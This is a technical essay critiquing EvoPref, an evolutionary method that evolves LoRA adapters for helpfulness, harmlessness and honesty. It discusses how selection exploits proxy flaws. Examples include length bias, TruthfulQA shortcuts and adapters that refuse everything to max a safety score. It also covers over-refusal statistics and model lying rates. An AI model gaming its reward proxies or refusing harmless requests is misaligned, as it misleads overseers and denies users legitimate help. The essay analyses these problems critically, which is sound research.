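*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Hong Kong, describes a substantially different algorithm under the same name. This version evolves 32 rank-16 adapters on Llama-3-8B for 200 generations. Its two objectives are an adapter's average score from a reward model and its distance from the most similar other adapter in the population. Harmlessness and honesty are no longer separate objectives.

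To calculate that distance, the program passes each adapter's answers through BERT, a small language model that turns text into vectors. It then reduces the vectors to three numbers per adapter, which are the adapter's coordinates in a behaviour space. An adapter scores well on the second objective if its nearest neighbour is far away.

This change matters more than the new base model or the longer run. The paper's version does not distinguish between two adapters that have equal scores but give different answers, whereas NSGA-II in the thesis favours keeping both. However, it still rewards diversity between models, so an adapter that gives the same kind of answer every time can earn a high second score if the other adapters answer differently.

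The second objective also depends on the rest of the population. If a new adapter gives answers similar to an older one's, the older adapter's score falls, and another solution may dominate it even though its answers have not changed. The archiving results discussed earlier assume that a solution's scores stay fixed, so they do not apply directly.

Guo measures coverage as the percentage of cells filled in a 75-cell behaviour grid. The final EvoPref set contains 28 adapters, and the comparison includes 28 DPO models trained with different random seeds.

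| Method | Coverage (%) | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| One DPO model | 34.7 | 0.88 |
| 28 DPO models | 54.3 | 0.86 |
| MO-RLHF | 63.8 | 0.85 |
| Group DPO | 68.4 | 0.84 |
| EvoPref | 81.7 | 0.83 |

EvoPref scores 47.0 points higher than the single DPO model. Using 28 DPO models instead of one, without evolution or any attempt to make them differ, gains 19.6 points, or 42% of that lead. EvoPref scores 27.4 points higher than the 28 models. Guo calls MO-RLHF the strongest non-evolutionary method and reports that EvoPref leads it by 17.9 points, but Group DPO scores higher than MO-RLHF in the same table, and EvoPref leads Group DPO by 13.3 points.

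Part of the ensemble's 19.6-point gain may come from producing more answers. A single DPO model fills 26 of the 75 cells, so the grid must count individual answers rather than models. If 28 models answer the same prompts, they produce 28 times as many answers as one, and more answers tend to fill more cells even when the models are identical. The thesis does not report a test that samples one DPO model 28 times per prompt, which would show how much of the gain needs separate models.

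EvoPref probably selects adapters in the same behaviour space that Guo uses to measure their variety. Guo describes only one such space for EvoPref. It has three dimensions, and 75 cells fit a three-dimensional grid such as 5 × 5 × 3. If the spaces are the same, EvoPref spent 200 generations spreading its adapters through the space in which Guo then counted filled cells, while DPO did not train its models to spread out. The result would still show that NSGA-II can spread language models along a measure of behaviour, which is not trivial with millions of parameters, but it would not show that people would notice more variety. A count of distinct ideas or a comparison by human readers would be a better test because the search did not optimise for either.

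EvoPref's extra coverage comes with lower reward. Its adapters average 0.83, compared with 0.88 for the single DPO model. The best adapter reaches 0.87, so Guo argues that the trade-off exists only at the population level. But a user gets one adapter at a time, and most of them must score below 0.87. Guo suggests choosing the adapter with a user profile or a prompt classifier, and the benefit would depend on how well that choice works.

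The thesis also includes a theorem that bounds how far EvoPref's coverage falls short of the best achievable. The bound's three terms shrink with more preference data, adapters and generations. Guo states that it gives a shortfall of about 0.13 for these settings, close to an observed 0.133, but the theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so it cannot yield a number by itself. Its proof also assumes that moving one adapter changes coverage by at most one cell. If each adapter fills only one cell, 28 adapters can cover at most 37% of the grid, less than half of the reported 81.7%, so the theorem and the table concern different quantities.

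The thesis is not a replication of the paper, although the number 47 appears in both. The paper reports a 47% relative fall in the collapse rate, from ORPO's 20.6% to EvoPref's 11.0%, while the thesis reports a 47-percentage-point difference in coverage between one DPO model and EvoPref. The base models, objectives and grids also differ, so neither result confirms the other.

The thesis is also inconsistent about where the search begins. The text describes adapters initialised with small random numbers, while a diagram caption describes a population that starts from DPO. If the caption is correct, EvoPref diversified models that DPO had already trained, rather than replacing gradient-based preference training.

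## What changes when the population members are adapters

The theorems about NSGA-II concern solutions such as strings of 40 or 80 bits, and an adapter is vastly larger. Each of Mistral-7B's 32 layers has a query matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and a value matrix with 1,024 rows and 4,096 columns. Guo and colleagues put a rank-16 adapter on both, so the search covers

32 × 16 × [(4,096 + 4,096) + (1,024 + 4,096)] = 6,815,744 numbers

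An EvoPref run tests 1,600 adapters, or one for every 4,260 parameters in an adapter. Other work suggests that such a sparse search can still find useful models near the base model. But EvoPref's crossover can scramble the adapters it combines, and some of the variety reported for EvoPref may come from adapters that changed the base model very little.

### What 1,600 evaluations can find

Suppose only one direction in this space improved the scores. At EvoPref's starting noise level of 0.01, a mutation has a length of about 0.01 × √6,815,744, or 26. It typically moves the adapter 0.01 in the useful direction, and the best of 32 mutations moves it about 0.02. Fifty generations of perfect selection would move an adapter about 1 unit in the useful direction and about 185 units in directions that do nothing. *Hyper-ES* (2026) makes this objection to evolving billions of weights, arguing that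 nearly all random changes are almost at right angles to the best one, so the search space must be small and contain useful directions.

A random change to the weights is much more likely to help if many directions improve the model. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, showed that fine-tuning in a much smaller space can work as well as fine-tuning in the full space of weights. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added random noise to the weights of models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights and counted how often a task score improved. Scores improved more often in larger models. Most of the improved models were specialists, better at one task and worse at others. They then drew 5,000 random variants, kept the best 50 and combined their answers by vote. This mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement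 learning for the same training compute, although part of the gain came from better formatting.

This is good evidence that random changes to a pretrained model can yield a varied set of useful models. However, the models differed in which tasks they did well, and most of those tasks had correct answers, so the result doesn't show that the models would tell different jokes.

Another approach is to shrink the search space first. In *ESSA*, Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter on examples, fixed the directions it had learned and let evolution adjust only their strengths, about 1,800 numbers for a seven-billion-weight model. EvoPref searches nearly 3,800 times as many, from a random start. On school mathematics problems, the trained adapter scored 72.3%. Random search over the strengths raised this to 84.2%, and ESSA's own algorithm reached 86.7%, so much of the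 gain came from choosing a good space to search. Korotyshova and colleagues also tested ESSA on Mistral-7B with HH-RLHF prompts, a setting close to EvoPref's. A GPT-4o judge preferred ESSA's answers in 12% of comparisons and a gradient-trained adapter's in 12%, and called the rest ties.

Restricting the search to adapters can also favour some objectives over others. The thesis *GA-LoRA* describes how adapters weaken the training signal from some objectives more than others. EvoPref's Pareto front therefore covers only rank-16 adapters on two matrices per layer, and training the full model may allow better trade-offs.

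### Small populations that produce one model

Evolution strategies (ES), which perturb one model many times and combine the perturbations, have worked well with small populations. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used populations of 30 to fine-tune all the weights of models with up to eight billion parameters. On Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to reach a target number by arithmetic, ES raised a three-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 10.0% to 60.5%, while the best GRPO run reached 32.5%. Fewer than 30 may be enough, since Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, got improvements with a population of two after they stopped normalising the rewards.

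In the version that Qiu and colleagues use, each step changes the weights θ to

θ + (α/N) × (Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z_Nε_N)

Here ε₁ to ε_N are the random perturbations, α sets the step size, and Z is the number of standard deviations by which a perturbed model's reward exceeds the average. A below-average perturbation has a negative Z, so the update moves away from it. The algorithm then discards all N perturbed models and starts again from the new θ.

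This update can improve a model even when every perturbed copy is worse than the original. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer et al., 2026) reports this for long stretches of training. In a space with billions of dimensions, random perturbations have almost the same length, so they do roughly the same general damage. Comparing each reward with the average removes this shared damage, and the remaining differences show which directions are better. Averaging the perturbations keeps the useful movement and cancels much of the rest. With seven billion weights, a single perturbation moves about 84,000 units in irrelevant directions for each useful unit, while an average of 30 moves about 15,000. When Dailey and colleagues followed only the best of the 30 perturbations, scaled down to the size of a normal update, the model still improved, but less.

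NSGA-II has no such averaging step. It selects whole adapters, and an offspring that survives keeps its entire mutation, including the irrelevant parts. If all 32 offspring were worse than their parents on every score, ES could still take a good step, whereas NSGA-II could only keep the parents. ES's success with 30 perturbations is therefore weak evidence that 32 adapters are enough for EvoPref. The difference may matter less early in training, because Dailey and colleagues found that many perturbed models beat the original at that stage.

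ES also does not keep the set of models that an archive is meant to provide. Its population exists for one step, and the run ends with a single model.

### Crossover between two adapters

EvoPref does average adapters in crossover. An average of the two parents' products, B₁A₁ and B₂A₂, could have rank 32, too large for a rank-16 adapter. Guo and colleagues therefore average the factors separately, with a random weight g between 0.3 and 0.7:

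B′ = gB₁ + (1 − g)B₂ and A′ = gA₁ + (1 − g)A₂

The child changes the base model by the product of these averages:

B′A′ = g²B₁A₁ + (1 − g)²B₂A₂ + g(1 − g)(B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

At g = 0.5, each parent's own change has a weight of one quarter, and the cross terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁ together have the remaining half. In an adapter, A extracts 16 features from a layer's input, and B determines what each feature adds to the output. A cross term connects one parent's features to the other parent's outputs, a pairing that neither parent used.

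The result of crossing two adapters depends on how each parent's update is factored into B and A. Since (−B)(−A) = BA, reversing every sign in an adapter leaves its effect on the model unchanged. But crossing the original with the reversed version at g = 0.5 makes both B′ and A′ zero, so two parents with identical behaviour produce the unmodified base model. Reordering the 16 columns of B and the matching rows of A also leaves BA unchanged but can change the child, and there are about 21 trillion possible orders.

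Researchers who evolve neural networks have long called a similar difficulty the competing conventions problem. A layer of ten neurons can be arranged in 3.6 million equivalent orders, so averaging two networks position by position can mix neurons that do unrelated jobs. Uriot and Izzo (2020), in *Safe Crossover of Neural Networks Through Neuron Alignment*, matched neurons by their responses to the same inputs before averaging. On two image-recognition tasks, the child networks kept their parents' abilities, which ordinary averaging had damaged. EvoPref's frozen base model fixes the order of the neurons, so the ambiguity exists only inside each adapter.

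The same algebra arises in federated learning, where several organisations train adapters on private data and a server averages them. *PreLort* (2026) identifies the cross terms as an obstacle, and *FedEx-LoRA* (2024) removes the error by adding a correction to the frozen base weights. That solution would not transfer directly to EvoPref, because each child would need its own correction and the adapters would no longer share a base. EvoPref could instead average the parents' matrix products and keep the closest rank-16 approximation, which does not depend on how each product is factored.

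There is a good reply on EvoPref's behalf. The child differs from a true average of the two products by

−g(1 − g)(B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂)

This error is small when the parents' factors are similar, as they will be if both recently descended from the same adapter. Suppose each parent starts near zero and accumulates 25 random mutations of equal size. At g = 0.5, the error is about 10% of the size of one parent's change if the parents share the first 20 mutations, and about 50% if they share none. *CFLoRA* (2026) analyses federated averaging in a similar way, through each adapter's deviations from shared factors.

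EvoPref's 32 starting adapters are unrelated, so early crossover should be the most disruptive. With purely random selection, the most recent common ancestor of two members of a population of 32 would be about 32 generations back on average. Real selection shortens that time, but the archive can still supply crossover partners from lineages that have died out in the population.

In the ablation, crossover at the default rate of 30% adds 3.5 points of coverage, so it probably does more good than harm at that rate. At a rate of 70%, coverage falls to 78.6%, slightly below the 79.0% without crossover. This is consistent with crossover helping at moderate rates but damaging too many offspring at high ones.

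### Distance between weights and distance between answers

Reversing the signs of both of an adapter's factors, B and A, leaves the product BA and the model's answers unchanged. Yet the original and reversed factors are as far apart as those of two adapters of that size can be, so crowding distance calculated from the factors would make the pair look very diverse. Comparing the products BA would correct this mistake, but could still overstate diversity because many changes to a model's weights hardly affect its answers.

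In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained copies of a four-billion-weight model with ES and GRPO. ES reached 75.1% on Countdown and GRPO reached 74.5%, but ES moved the weights 87 times as far, in a nearly perpendicular direction. Most of that movement was a random walk. Hoy and colleagues derive its expected length as α√(dT/N) for d weights, T steps and N perturbations, which gives about 87 for their settings, close to the 87.28 they measured. Models partway along the straight line between the two solutions also performed well, so the distance did not mark a boundary between different kinds of solution.

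The two models' equal accuracy shows that a large distance between weights is not evidence of an equally large difference in behaviour. A small distance doesn't guarantee similar behaviour either, since GRPO gained nearly as much accuracy while barely changing the weights. Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the two models gave the same answers, so telling whether two adapters answer differently requires comparing their answers.

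### Adapters that change the model less

A model that training has barely changed keeps most of its original variety. EvoPref's adapters start near zero, so the first ones are probably close to the base model. If many stay close, EvoPref could look less collapsed than DPO because it trained the model less.

Two of Guo and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Random search, which returns a single adapter, has a Self-BLEU of 0.379 against DPO's 0.414, so it repeats wording less with hardly any optimisation. When EvoPref starts with mutations ten times smaller than usual, its coverage is still 78.2%, 11 percentage points above DPO's. Because an adapter's effect is the product of two factors, mutations that small should change the model's weights about a hundred times less, unless the adapter's initial values, whose size the paper doesn't state, are much larger than the mutations.

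The default mutations could still carry some adapters far from where they started. When an adapter is near zero, one mutation changes each affected weight by about 0.0008, assuming the usual scaling rule, which here doubles BA. That is close to the noise of 0.001 that Gan and Isola used. Fifty successive mutations would change each weight by about 0.04. Selection may reject most adapters that drift so far, but Guo and colleagues do not report how far the survivors moved.

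Staying close to the starting model does not guarantee variety either. Korotyshova and colleagues compared ESSA with GRPO on a dataset of preferences about assistant answers. ESSA changed its adapter less than GRPO did. Its entropy, which measures how unpredictable the output is, rose only from 0.642 to 0.735, while GRPO's reached 1.973. The starting model was already narrow, and ESSA preserved much of that narrowness. EvoPref also starts from a fine-tuned model, so its adapters may have inherited some repetition.

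Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, addressed the "changed less" explanation for ES by including the base model in their comparison. They sampled up to 128 answers per mathematics problem and counted a problem as solved if any answer was correct. With many samples, models trained by reinforcement learning often solved fewer problems than the base model, while ES models solved more. On one set of olympiad problems, ES gained 56 problems that the base model failed and lost 15 that it solved. Reinforcement learning gained 33 and lost 49. The gains show that ES had learned something, and the varied answers came from a single model. But these problems have correct answers, and the comparison did not control for how far each model had moved from the base.

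KL divergence measures that distance by comparing answers, so it is a better measure than the change in weights. Qiu and colleagues used it when they trained models to answer briefly. One ES setting earned a reward of 0.919 with a KL of 0.813 from the base model, while a GRPO setting earned 0.911 with a KL of 1.591. ES therefore achieved a similar reward while changing the model less. Results on one task may not carry over to others, though. When Hoy and colleagues trained models on several tasks in turn, ES training on mathematics shifted answers about chemistry by a KL of 0.62, compared with 0.01 for GRPO. They also cite *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), which found that ES caused more forgetting than GRPO in smaller models.

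*RL's Razor* (2025) gives another reason to compare models at equal KL. It found that KL from the base model on the new task predicted how much a model forgot, whichever method had trained it. For a given reward function and KL from the reference model, no model can score higher than the RLHF optimum π*. If evolution does better than DPO or GRPO at equal KL, the gradient method either fell short of that optimum or had a different target.

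A fair test of EvoPref would include Mistral-7B-Instruct without an adapter, along with DPO and ORPO models trained with penalties of different strengths, or saved at different points in training, to cover the same range of KL as the evolved adapters. The tester would sample every model repeatedly on the same open-ended prompts and compare variety and reward between models with equal KL on those prompts. Guo and colleagues gave the methods equal computing budgets, but this does not equalise how much training changes the model. If a lightly trained DPO model matched an evolved adapter in variety and reward at the same KL, gentler training would have achieved that adapter's variety without a population.

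## What changes when the objectives are helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty

Comparing variety and reward at equal KL is informative only if the reward measures something people want. EvoPref scores its adapters on helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, but each score is an automatic proxy that misses part of the quality it is meant to measure. NSGA-II also treats the three as objectives that can be traded off against one another, which is a poor fit for harmlessness.

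### Where the three objectives come from

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, defined an aligned AI system as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. In their account, a helpful assistant attempts the task clearly and concisely and asks for missing details. An honest one gives accurate information, is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence, and does not overstate its abilities. A harmless one avoids offence and discrimination and politely refuses to help with dangerous acts.

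Askell and colleagues did not intend helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty as independent axes. If being harmed is never in a person's interest, and withholding a benefit always counts as harm, then helpfulness and harmlessness are the same thing. Honesty follows from them, because people value it. They kept the three apart because each draws attention to a different kind of failure, and they considered adding a fourth, responsiveness to feedback and instructions. On this view, the remaining conflicts are between people, as when one person wants help building a bomb to use on others.

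### What the proxies miss

The reward model behind EvoPref's helpfulness score rates single replies, so it cannot measure whether a clarifying question led to a better answer later. Askell and colleagues suspected that models trained only to rank texts tend to learn trivial features such as length. A reward model with that weakness could score long replies above concise ones, even though their definition of helpfulness includes concision.

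Llama Guard counts a refusal as safe, so an adapter that refused every request, including harmless ones, should get a perfect harmlessness score. The classifier's yes-or-no label also leaves out severity, so a mild insult counts as much as working instructions for a weapon. Such labels also depend on the judge. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) used two language models to judge the replies of 21 openly available models. The judges largely agreed on how often models refused harmless prompts but differed substantially on how often models gave harmful answers.

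The honesty score is accuracy on 100 TruthfulQA questions, which does not measure honesty. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured the two separately. They gave each model a task that created pressure to state something false, then asked about the same fact several times in neutral terms to establish what it consistently answered. They counted a lie when the statement under pressure contradicted the neutral answer, whether or not the neutral answer was correct. Of the ten models whose rates they list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least, in 26.6% of cases, and Grok 2 most, in 63.0%. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A test of accuracy would therefore not show whether newer models lie more or less often.

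EvoPref's adapters share a base model and receive no new facts during the search, so differences in their TruthfulQA scores probably reflect how they use the base model's knowledge. The differences could also reflect a preference for wording typical of correct answers. TurnTrout (2025) reports in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version of the test without reading the questions, using tricks such as picking the odd one out and eliminating answers that paraphrased each other.

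Lin, Hilton and Evans, who introduced the test in *TruthfulQA* (2022), responded with a version that offers one correct and one incorrect answer, but this version also has shortcuts. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers' wording, such as length, hedging and the number of negations. Without the questions, it labelled answers as correct or incorrect with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Negation was the most useful feature, partly because "no" is often the right reply to a misconception. The result shows that the shortcut is available, but not that language models use it.

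Guo and colleagues do not specify the format they used, but it was probably the original multiple-choice version or free-form answers, because their final test has all 817 questions and the two-answer version has only 790. If it was multiple choice, EvoPref's score of 53.3% was low enough that shortcuts could still have raised it considerably.

### How far the objectives conflict

Across EvoPref's archives, helpfulness correlates at −0.67 with harmlessness and −0.31 with honesty, while honesty and harmlessness correlate at 0.18. Guo and colleagues treat the first figure as confirmation that helpfulness and safety sometimes conflict. But selection by dominance creates negative correlations even between unrelated scores. If no member of a set dominates another on two objectives, ranking the set by one score reverses the ranking by the other, so the rank correlation is exactly −1. The effect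 is weaker with three objectives, and EvoPref's archive also holds some dominated adapters, so selection may explain only part of the −0.67. A sample of unselected adapters would give a better estimate of the conflict.

There is independent evidence that these objectives conflict. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, report that safety training often makes models refuse harmless prompts more often. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) reports an extreme case in which a defence let only 5.46% of attacks succeed but had an average over-refusal rate of 75.96%. Li, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*, argue that favouring one objective typically makes a model worse on the others.

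Much of this conflict comes from mistaking harmless requests for harmful ones. Suppose a model gives each prompt a suspicion score and refuses those that score above a threshold. Scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 for harmless prompts and one centred on 2 for harmful prompts, both with a standard deviation of 1. With the threshold at 1, the model refuses 16% of harmless prompts and answers 16% of harmful ones. Lowering the threshold until it answers only 5% of harmful prompts raises false refusals to 36%. If better training moved the centre of the harmful prompts' curve to 4, the model could still answer only 5% of harmful prompts while refusing fewer than 1% of harmless ones.

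Recent training methods have produced improvements of this kind:

- Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Waltz*, trained one model to answer and another to give it feedback. Unsafe replies fell from 39.0% to 4.6% on one test, and false refusals fell from 45.3% to 9.9% on another.
- Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, removed stock refusal sentences from the training examples and kept only the explanations. This reduced false refusals at a comparable level of safety.
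- Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, compared two OpenAI models that differed only in safety training. One had learned to refuse or comply, the other to be as helpful as safety rules allowed. Human reviewers rated 87% of the first model's replies safe and 90% of the second's. They found the second model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the first's in 30%.
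- Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead*, report gains on tests of all three qualities, including TruthfulQA.

The OpenAI training counts a refusal that offers a safe alternative as partly helpful, which removes some of the conflict by definition. However, the human reviewers simply chose the reply they found more helpful. Much of the trade-off therefore seems to come from particular training methods, though a request for bomb-making instructions will always put one person's wishes in conflict with other people's safety.

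When objectives conflict less, fewer solutions are Pareto-optimal, so an archive has less to store. *Analyzing the Effect of Objective Correlation on the Efficient Set of MNK-Landscapes* (Verel, Liefooghe and colleagues, 2012) examined every 18-bit string on artificial problems with an adjustable correlation between objectives. With five objectives, about 10% of the 262,144 strings were Pareto-optimal when the objectives conflicted slightly, and about 0.001% when they nearly coincided. *Impacts of Single-objective Landscapes on Multi-objective Optimization* (2026) also found fewer Pareto-optimal solutions as correlation rose. *Pareto Local Optima of Multiobjective NK-Landscapes with Correlated Objectives* (2012) counted the solutions that no neighbouring solution dominates. With two objectives, the average count fell from 82,093 at a correlation of −0.9 to 672 at 0.9.

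When objectives agree completely, the Pareto front is a single point. If one adapter were the most helpful, harmless and honest, a strict Pareto archive would keep only that adapter and any exact ties. EvoPref's grid would still hold others, but each would be worse on at least one score and better on none. Progress on the three objectives would thus remove the archive's source of variety, even though people would still want varied outputs, such as different jokes.

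### Extremes and safety floors

Better training is more likely to bend the front into a corner than to shrink it to a point, because a model that refuses everything still gives no harmful answers and one that refuses nothing still has no false refusals. The table shows an example from tests by Al Hasan and Biswas. It gives the percentage of harmless prompts that each of five models refused and the percentage of toxic prompts that each answered harmfully, so lower is better in both columns.

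| Model | False refusals (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12 | 0.30 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26 | 29.71 |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70 | 11.70 |

Qwen dominates Llama and Airavata, but not Falcon, which gave no harmful answers, or DeepSeek, which refused 0.54 percentage points fewer harmless prompts than Qwen. If NSGA-II could keep only two models, it would keep Falcon and DeepSeek, because they have the extreme scores, and delete Qwen. It would keep DeepSeek because of that small difference in refusals, even though DeepSeek answered almost 30% of toxic prompts harmfully. If NSGA-II could keep more models, it would keep Qwen too, but the other two would still have priority.

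Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.03. A trade-off could still exist within one training method, because some developers train better models, which lowers both rates.

NSGA-II gives an infinite crowding distance to the adapters with the highest and lowest scores on each objective in its first layer. It therefore keeps the most helpful adapter however unsafe it is, and the safest however useless. With two objectives, the adapter that scores lowest on one scores highest on the other, but with three, NSGA-II also keeps the most harmful adapter in the first layer even if it is neither the most helpful nor the most honest.

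In engineering design, the extremes of a trade-off are often usable. One cyclist may want the lightest frame and another the cheapest, but both need a frame that won't snap, so the designer treats strength as a requirement and trades weight against price. Harmlessness is more like strength than price. At the helpful end of EvoPref's front, harmlessness is 0.76, which means that Llama Guard labelled about 24% of replies unsafe. Guo and colleagues describe such adapters as occasionally bordering on sensitive territory, which understates the problem, even if many of the prompts invited harmful answers.

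The natural reply is to set a minimum, such as 90% safe replies. Deb and colleagues included a rule for such constraints in the original NSGA-II. A solution that meets the constraint ranks above any that does not, and if two solutions fail, the one closer to meeting it ranks higher. Ordinary dominance decides only between solutions that meet the constraint. An adapter with 76% safe replies would therefore survive only if there were too few higher-ranked adapters to fill the population.

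Gradient training can use similar rules. *SPA* (Huang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) trained models on pairs in which the preferred answer was safer, or equally safe and more helpful. This is stricter than a floor, because no gain in helpfulness can make up for any loss of safety. Yuan and colleagues instead multiplied each answer's helpfulness by its safety, both between 0 and 1, so a clearly unsafe answer received no reward. A product still lets helpfulness make up for some loss of safety, since an answer with helpfulness 1 and safety 0.6 scores higher than a fully safe answer with helpfulness 0.5. But it keeps clearly unsafe answers from being rewarded as helpful. Under EvoPref's separate averages, detailed instructions for a crime raise an adapter's helpfulness score if the reward model rates them as helpful, even as they lower its harmlessness score.

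Alternatively, developers can search without a floor and apply one when they choose from the archive, as Guo and colleagues do when they pick a safe adapter with acceptable helpfulness. A floor of 0.90 would exclude their whole helpful group, about a third of the archive. Applying the floor afterwards lets a children's tutor and a tool for security researchers have different floors. It also keeps unsafe adapters in the search, and their mutations may prove useful in safer offspring. But a search limited to 1,600 tests then uses many of them on adapters that nobody should deploy.

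### Lucky scores

A floor works only if the scores are reliable. If an adapter's true rate of safe replies is 90%, its measured rate on 256 prompts has a standard error of

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 256) ≈ 0.019

or 1.9 percentage points. That is small for one adapter, but a search picks winners from many. If 1,600 adapters all had a true rate of 90% and independent errors, the luckiest would score about 96%.

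The errors in EvoPref's scores are not fully independent, because all adapters in a generation answer the same prompts. This makes comparisons within a generation fairer, but an easy batch raises every adapter's score. If the batch were the only source of error, EvoPref would have 50 independent errors instead of 1,600, and the generation with the easiest batch would score about 4 points too high.

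Such lucky scores persist in the archive because the published procedure includes no re-testing. Suppose an adapter whose true rate is 87% gives 238 safe replies out of 256, or 93%. Among 1,600 such adapters with independent errors, two or three would do at least this well. The lucky adapter enters a cell for harmlessness above 0.9, although its true rate is lower. To replace it, an adapter with a true rate of 91% would have to match or beat all three of its scores, and would reach 238 safe replies only about one time in six.

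Noise can also look like diversity. An adapter with a true rate of exactly 0.9 will score above that in some tests and below it in others, so two copies can occupy different cells and count as two solutions. If 1,600 identical adapters had independent random errors in all three scores, with no ties, about 32 of them would appear undominated on average, enough to fill EvoPref's population with trade-offs that don't exist.

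Re-testing each of the 187 archived adapters on 256 new prompts would take about 48,000 replies, only 12% of the number in the search. The new scores would still have a standard error of about 2 points, but they would no longer favour adapters that had been lucky the first time. The honesty re-test would also need new questions, because repeating the same 100 would again favour adapters that happened to suit them.

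### Flaws that selection finds

More testing does not correct a proxy's systematic flaws. If the reward model gives longer answers higher scores, a long-winded adapter will score well on every batch. An adapter that tends to answer "no" may gain on TruthfulQA, and one that refuses too readily will gain on harmlessness. Random mutation produces various small tendencies like these, and selection keeps those that raise a score, whether or not they improve the quality the score is meant to measure.

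Pareto selection makes it easier for an adapter with such a habit to survive. Under a weighted average, the habit must raise one score enough to offset any losses on the others, whereas under NSGA-II the highest score on one objective is enough. The adapter with that score is also the one most likely to have benefited from luck or a flaw in the proxy. But a habit that harms another score is less likely to take over the whole population, because adapters with better balance remain undominated. A developer could then find those alternatives with a second reward model, a different safety judge or human readers. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their proxies are imperfect and that human evaluation would strengthen their claims.

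### What the three scores leave out

Humour, style, viewpoint and form can all collapse without changing any of the three scores. An adapter can begin every story the same way or turn all advice into a bulleted list without losing helpfulness, just as it can when it repeats one coffee joke. The harmlessness score doesn't change because Llama Guard labels such replies safe, and the honesty score doesn't change because a test of common misconceptions contains no requests for stories or advice.

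Viewpoint collapse can even raise a score. Askell and colleagues point out that a single assistant is very unlikely to be fully aligned with two people, because their values will differ somewhere. An archive could in principle offer each person a different adapter. But EvoPref uses one reward model for everyone, and if that model reflects majority taste, an adapter that suits a minority gets a lower helpfulness score. An adapter that suits the majority and is at least as harmless and honest can then dominate it.

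## Different scores and different behaviour

Researchers in evolutionary optimisation have known for about twenty years that a population can have widely spread scores even when its solutions are nearly alike, and that solutions with little in common can have the same scores. Their evidence comes from spacecraft, engines and artificial test problems, but both mismatches can also occur with adapters.

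### Decision space and objective space

A problem's decision space contains every possible solution, described by the numbers a designer can change, and its objective space contains the solutions' scores. An adapter in EvoPref has 6,815,744 coordinates in decision space but only three in objective space, so many different adapters must have nearly the same scores.

Different solutions with the same scores are called equivalent. Tanabe and Ishibuchi (2020), in *A Review of Evolutionary Multi-modal Multi-objective Optimization*, also count near misses. They treat solutions x₁ and x₂ as equivalent if

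‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ δ

where f lists a solution's scores and δ is a tolerance that the user chooses. One of their examples is a space mission with two objectives, both better when lower. A launch on day 782 scores (0.462, 1001.7), and a launch on day 1,222 scores (0.463, 1005.3). The first plan dominates the second, so a Pareto archive would discard the second. But the scores differ by less than 0.4%, and a team that missed the first launch date would be glad of a plan for 440 days later.

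In some problems, different sets of solutions can each produce the whole Pareto front. In *Pareto Set and EMOA Behavior for Simple Multimodal Multiobjective Functions*, Preuss, Naujoks and Rudolph built a problem called Two-on-One, in which each solution is a pair of numbers. In its symmetrical version, reversing the signs of both numbers leaves both scores unchanged. An algorithm can therefore cover the entire front while finding only half of the optimal solutions.

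### Why equivalent solutions disappear

Rudolph, Naujoks and Preuss (2007), in *Capabilities of EMOA to Detect and Preserve Equivalent Pareto Subsets*, investigated whether standard algorithms can find and keep such equivalent sets. They describe the task as demanding for the most commonly used algorithms, and developed a special one that does it reliably. Tanabe and Ishibuchi note that NSGA-II and SPEA2 have no mechanism for maintaining variety in decision space. More recently, *Mapping the Fitness Landscape* (2026) warns that NSGA-II, SPEA2 and MOEA/D can collapse to a few regions of decision space while the front looks well covered.

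Peng and Ishibuchi (2021) explain in *Niching Diversity Estimation for Multi-modal Multi-objective Optimization* that spacing rules make the loss more likely, because equivalent solutions occupy the same place in objective space and crowd each other. Suppose NSGA-II has to delete one of these five invented adapters, which differ in what they recommend for reducing income inequality.

| Adapter | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Recommendation | Crowding distance |
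|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.60 | Minimum wage | infinite |
| Q | 0.80 | 0.75 | Minimum wage | 0.83 or 0.67 |
| R | 0.80 | 0.75 | Job training | 0.67 or 0.83 |
| S | 0.70 | 0.85 | Minimum wage | 1.17 |
| T | 0.60 | 0.90 | Minimum wage | infinite |

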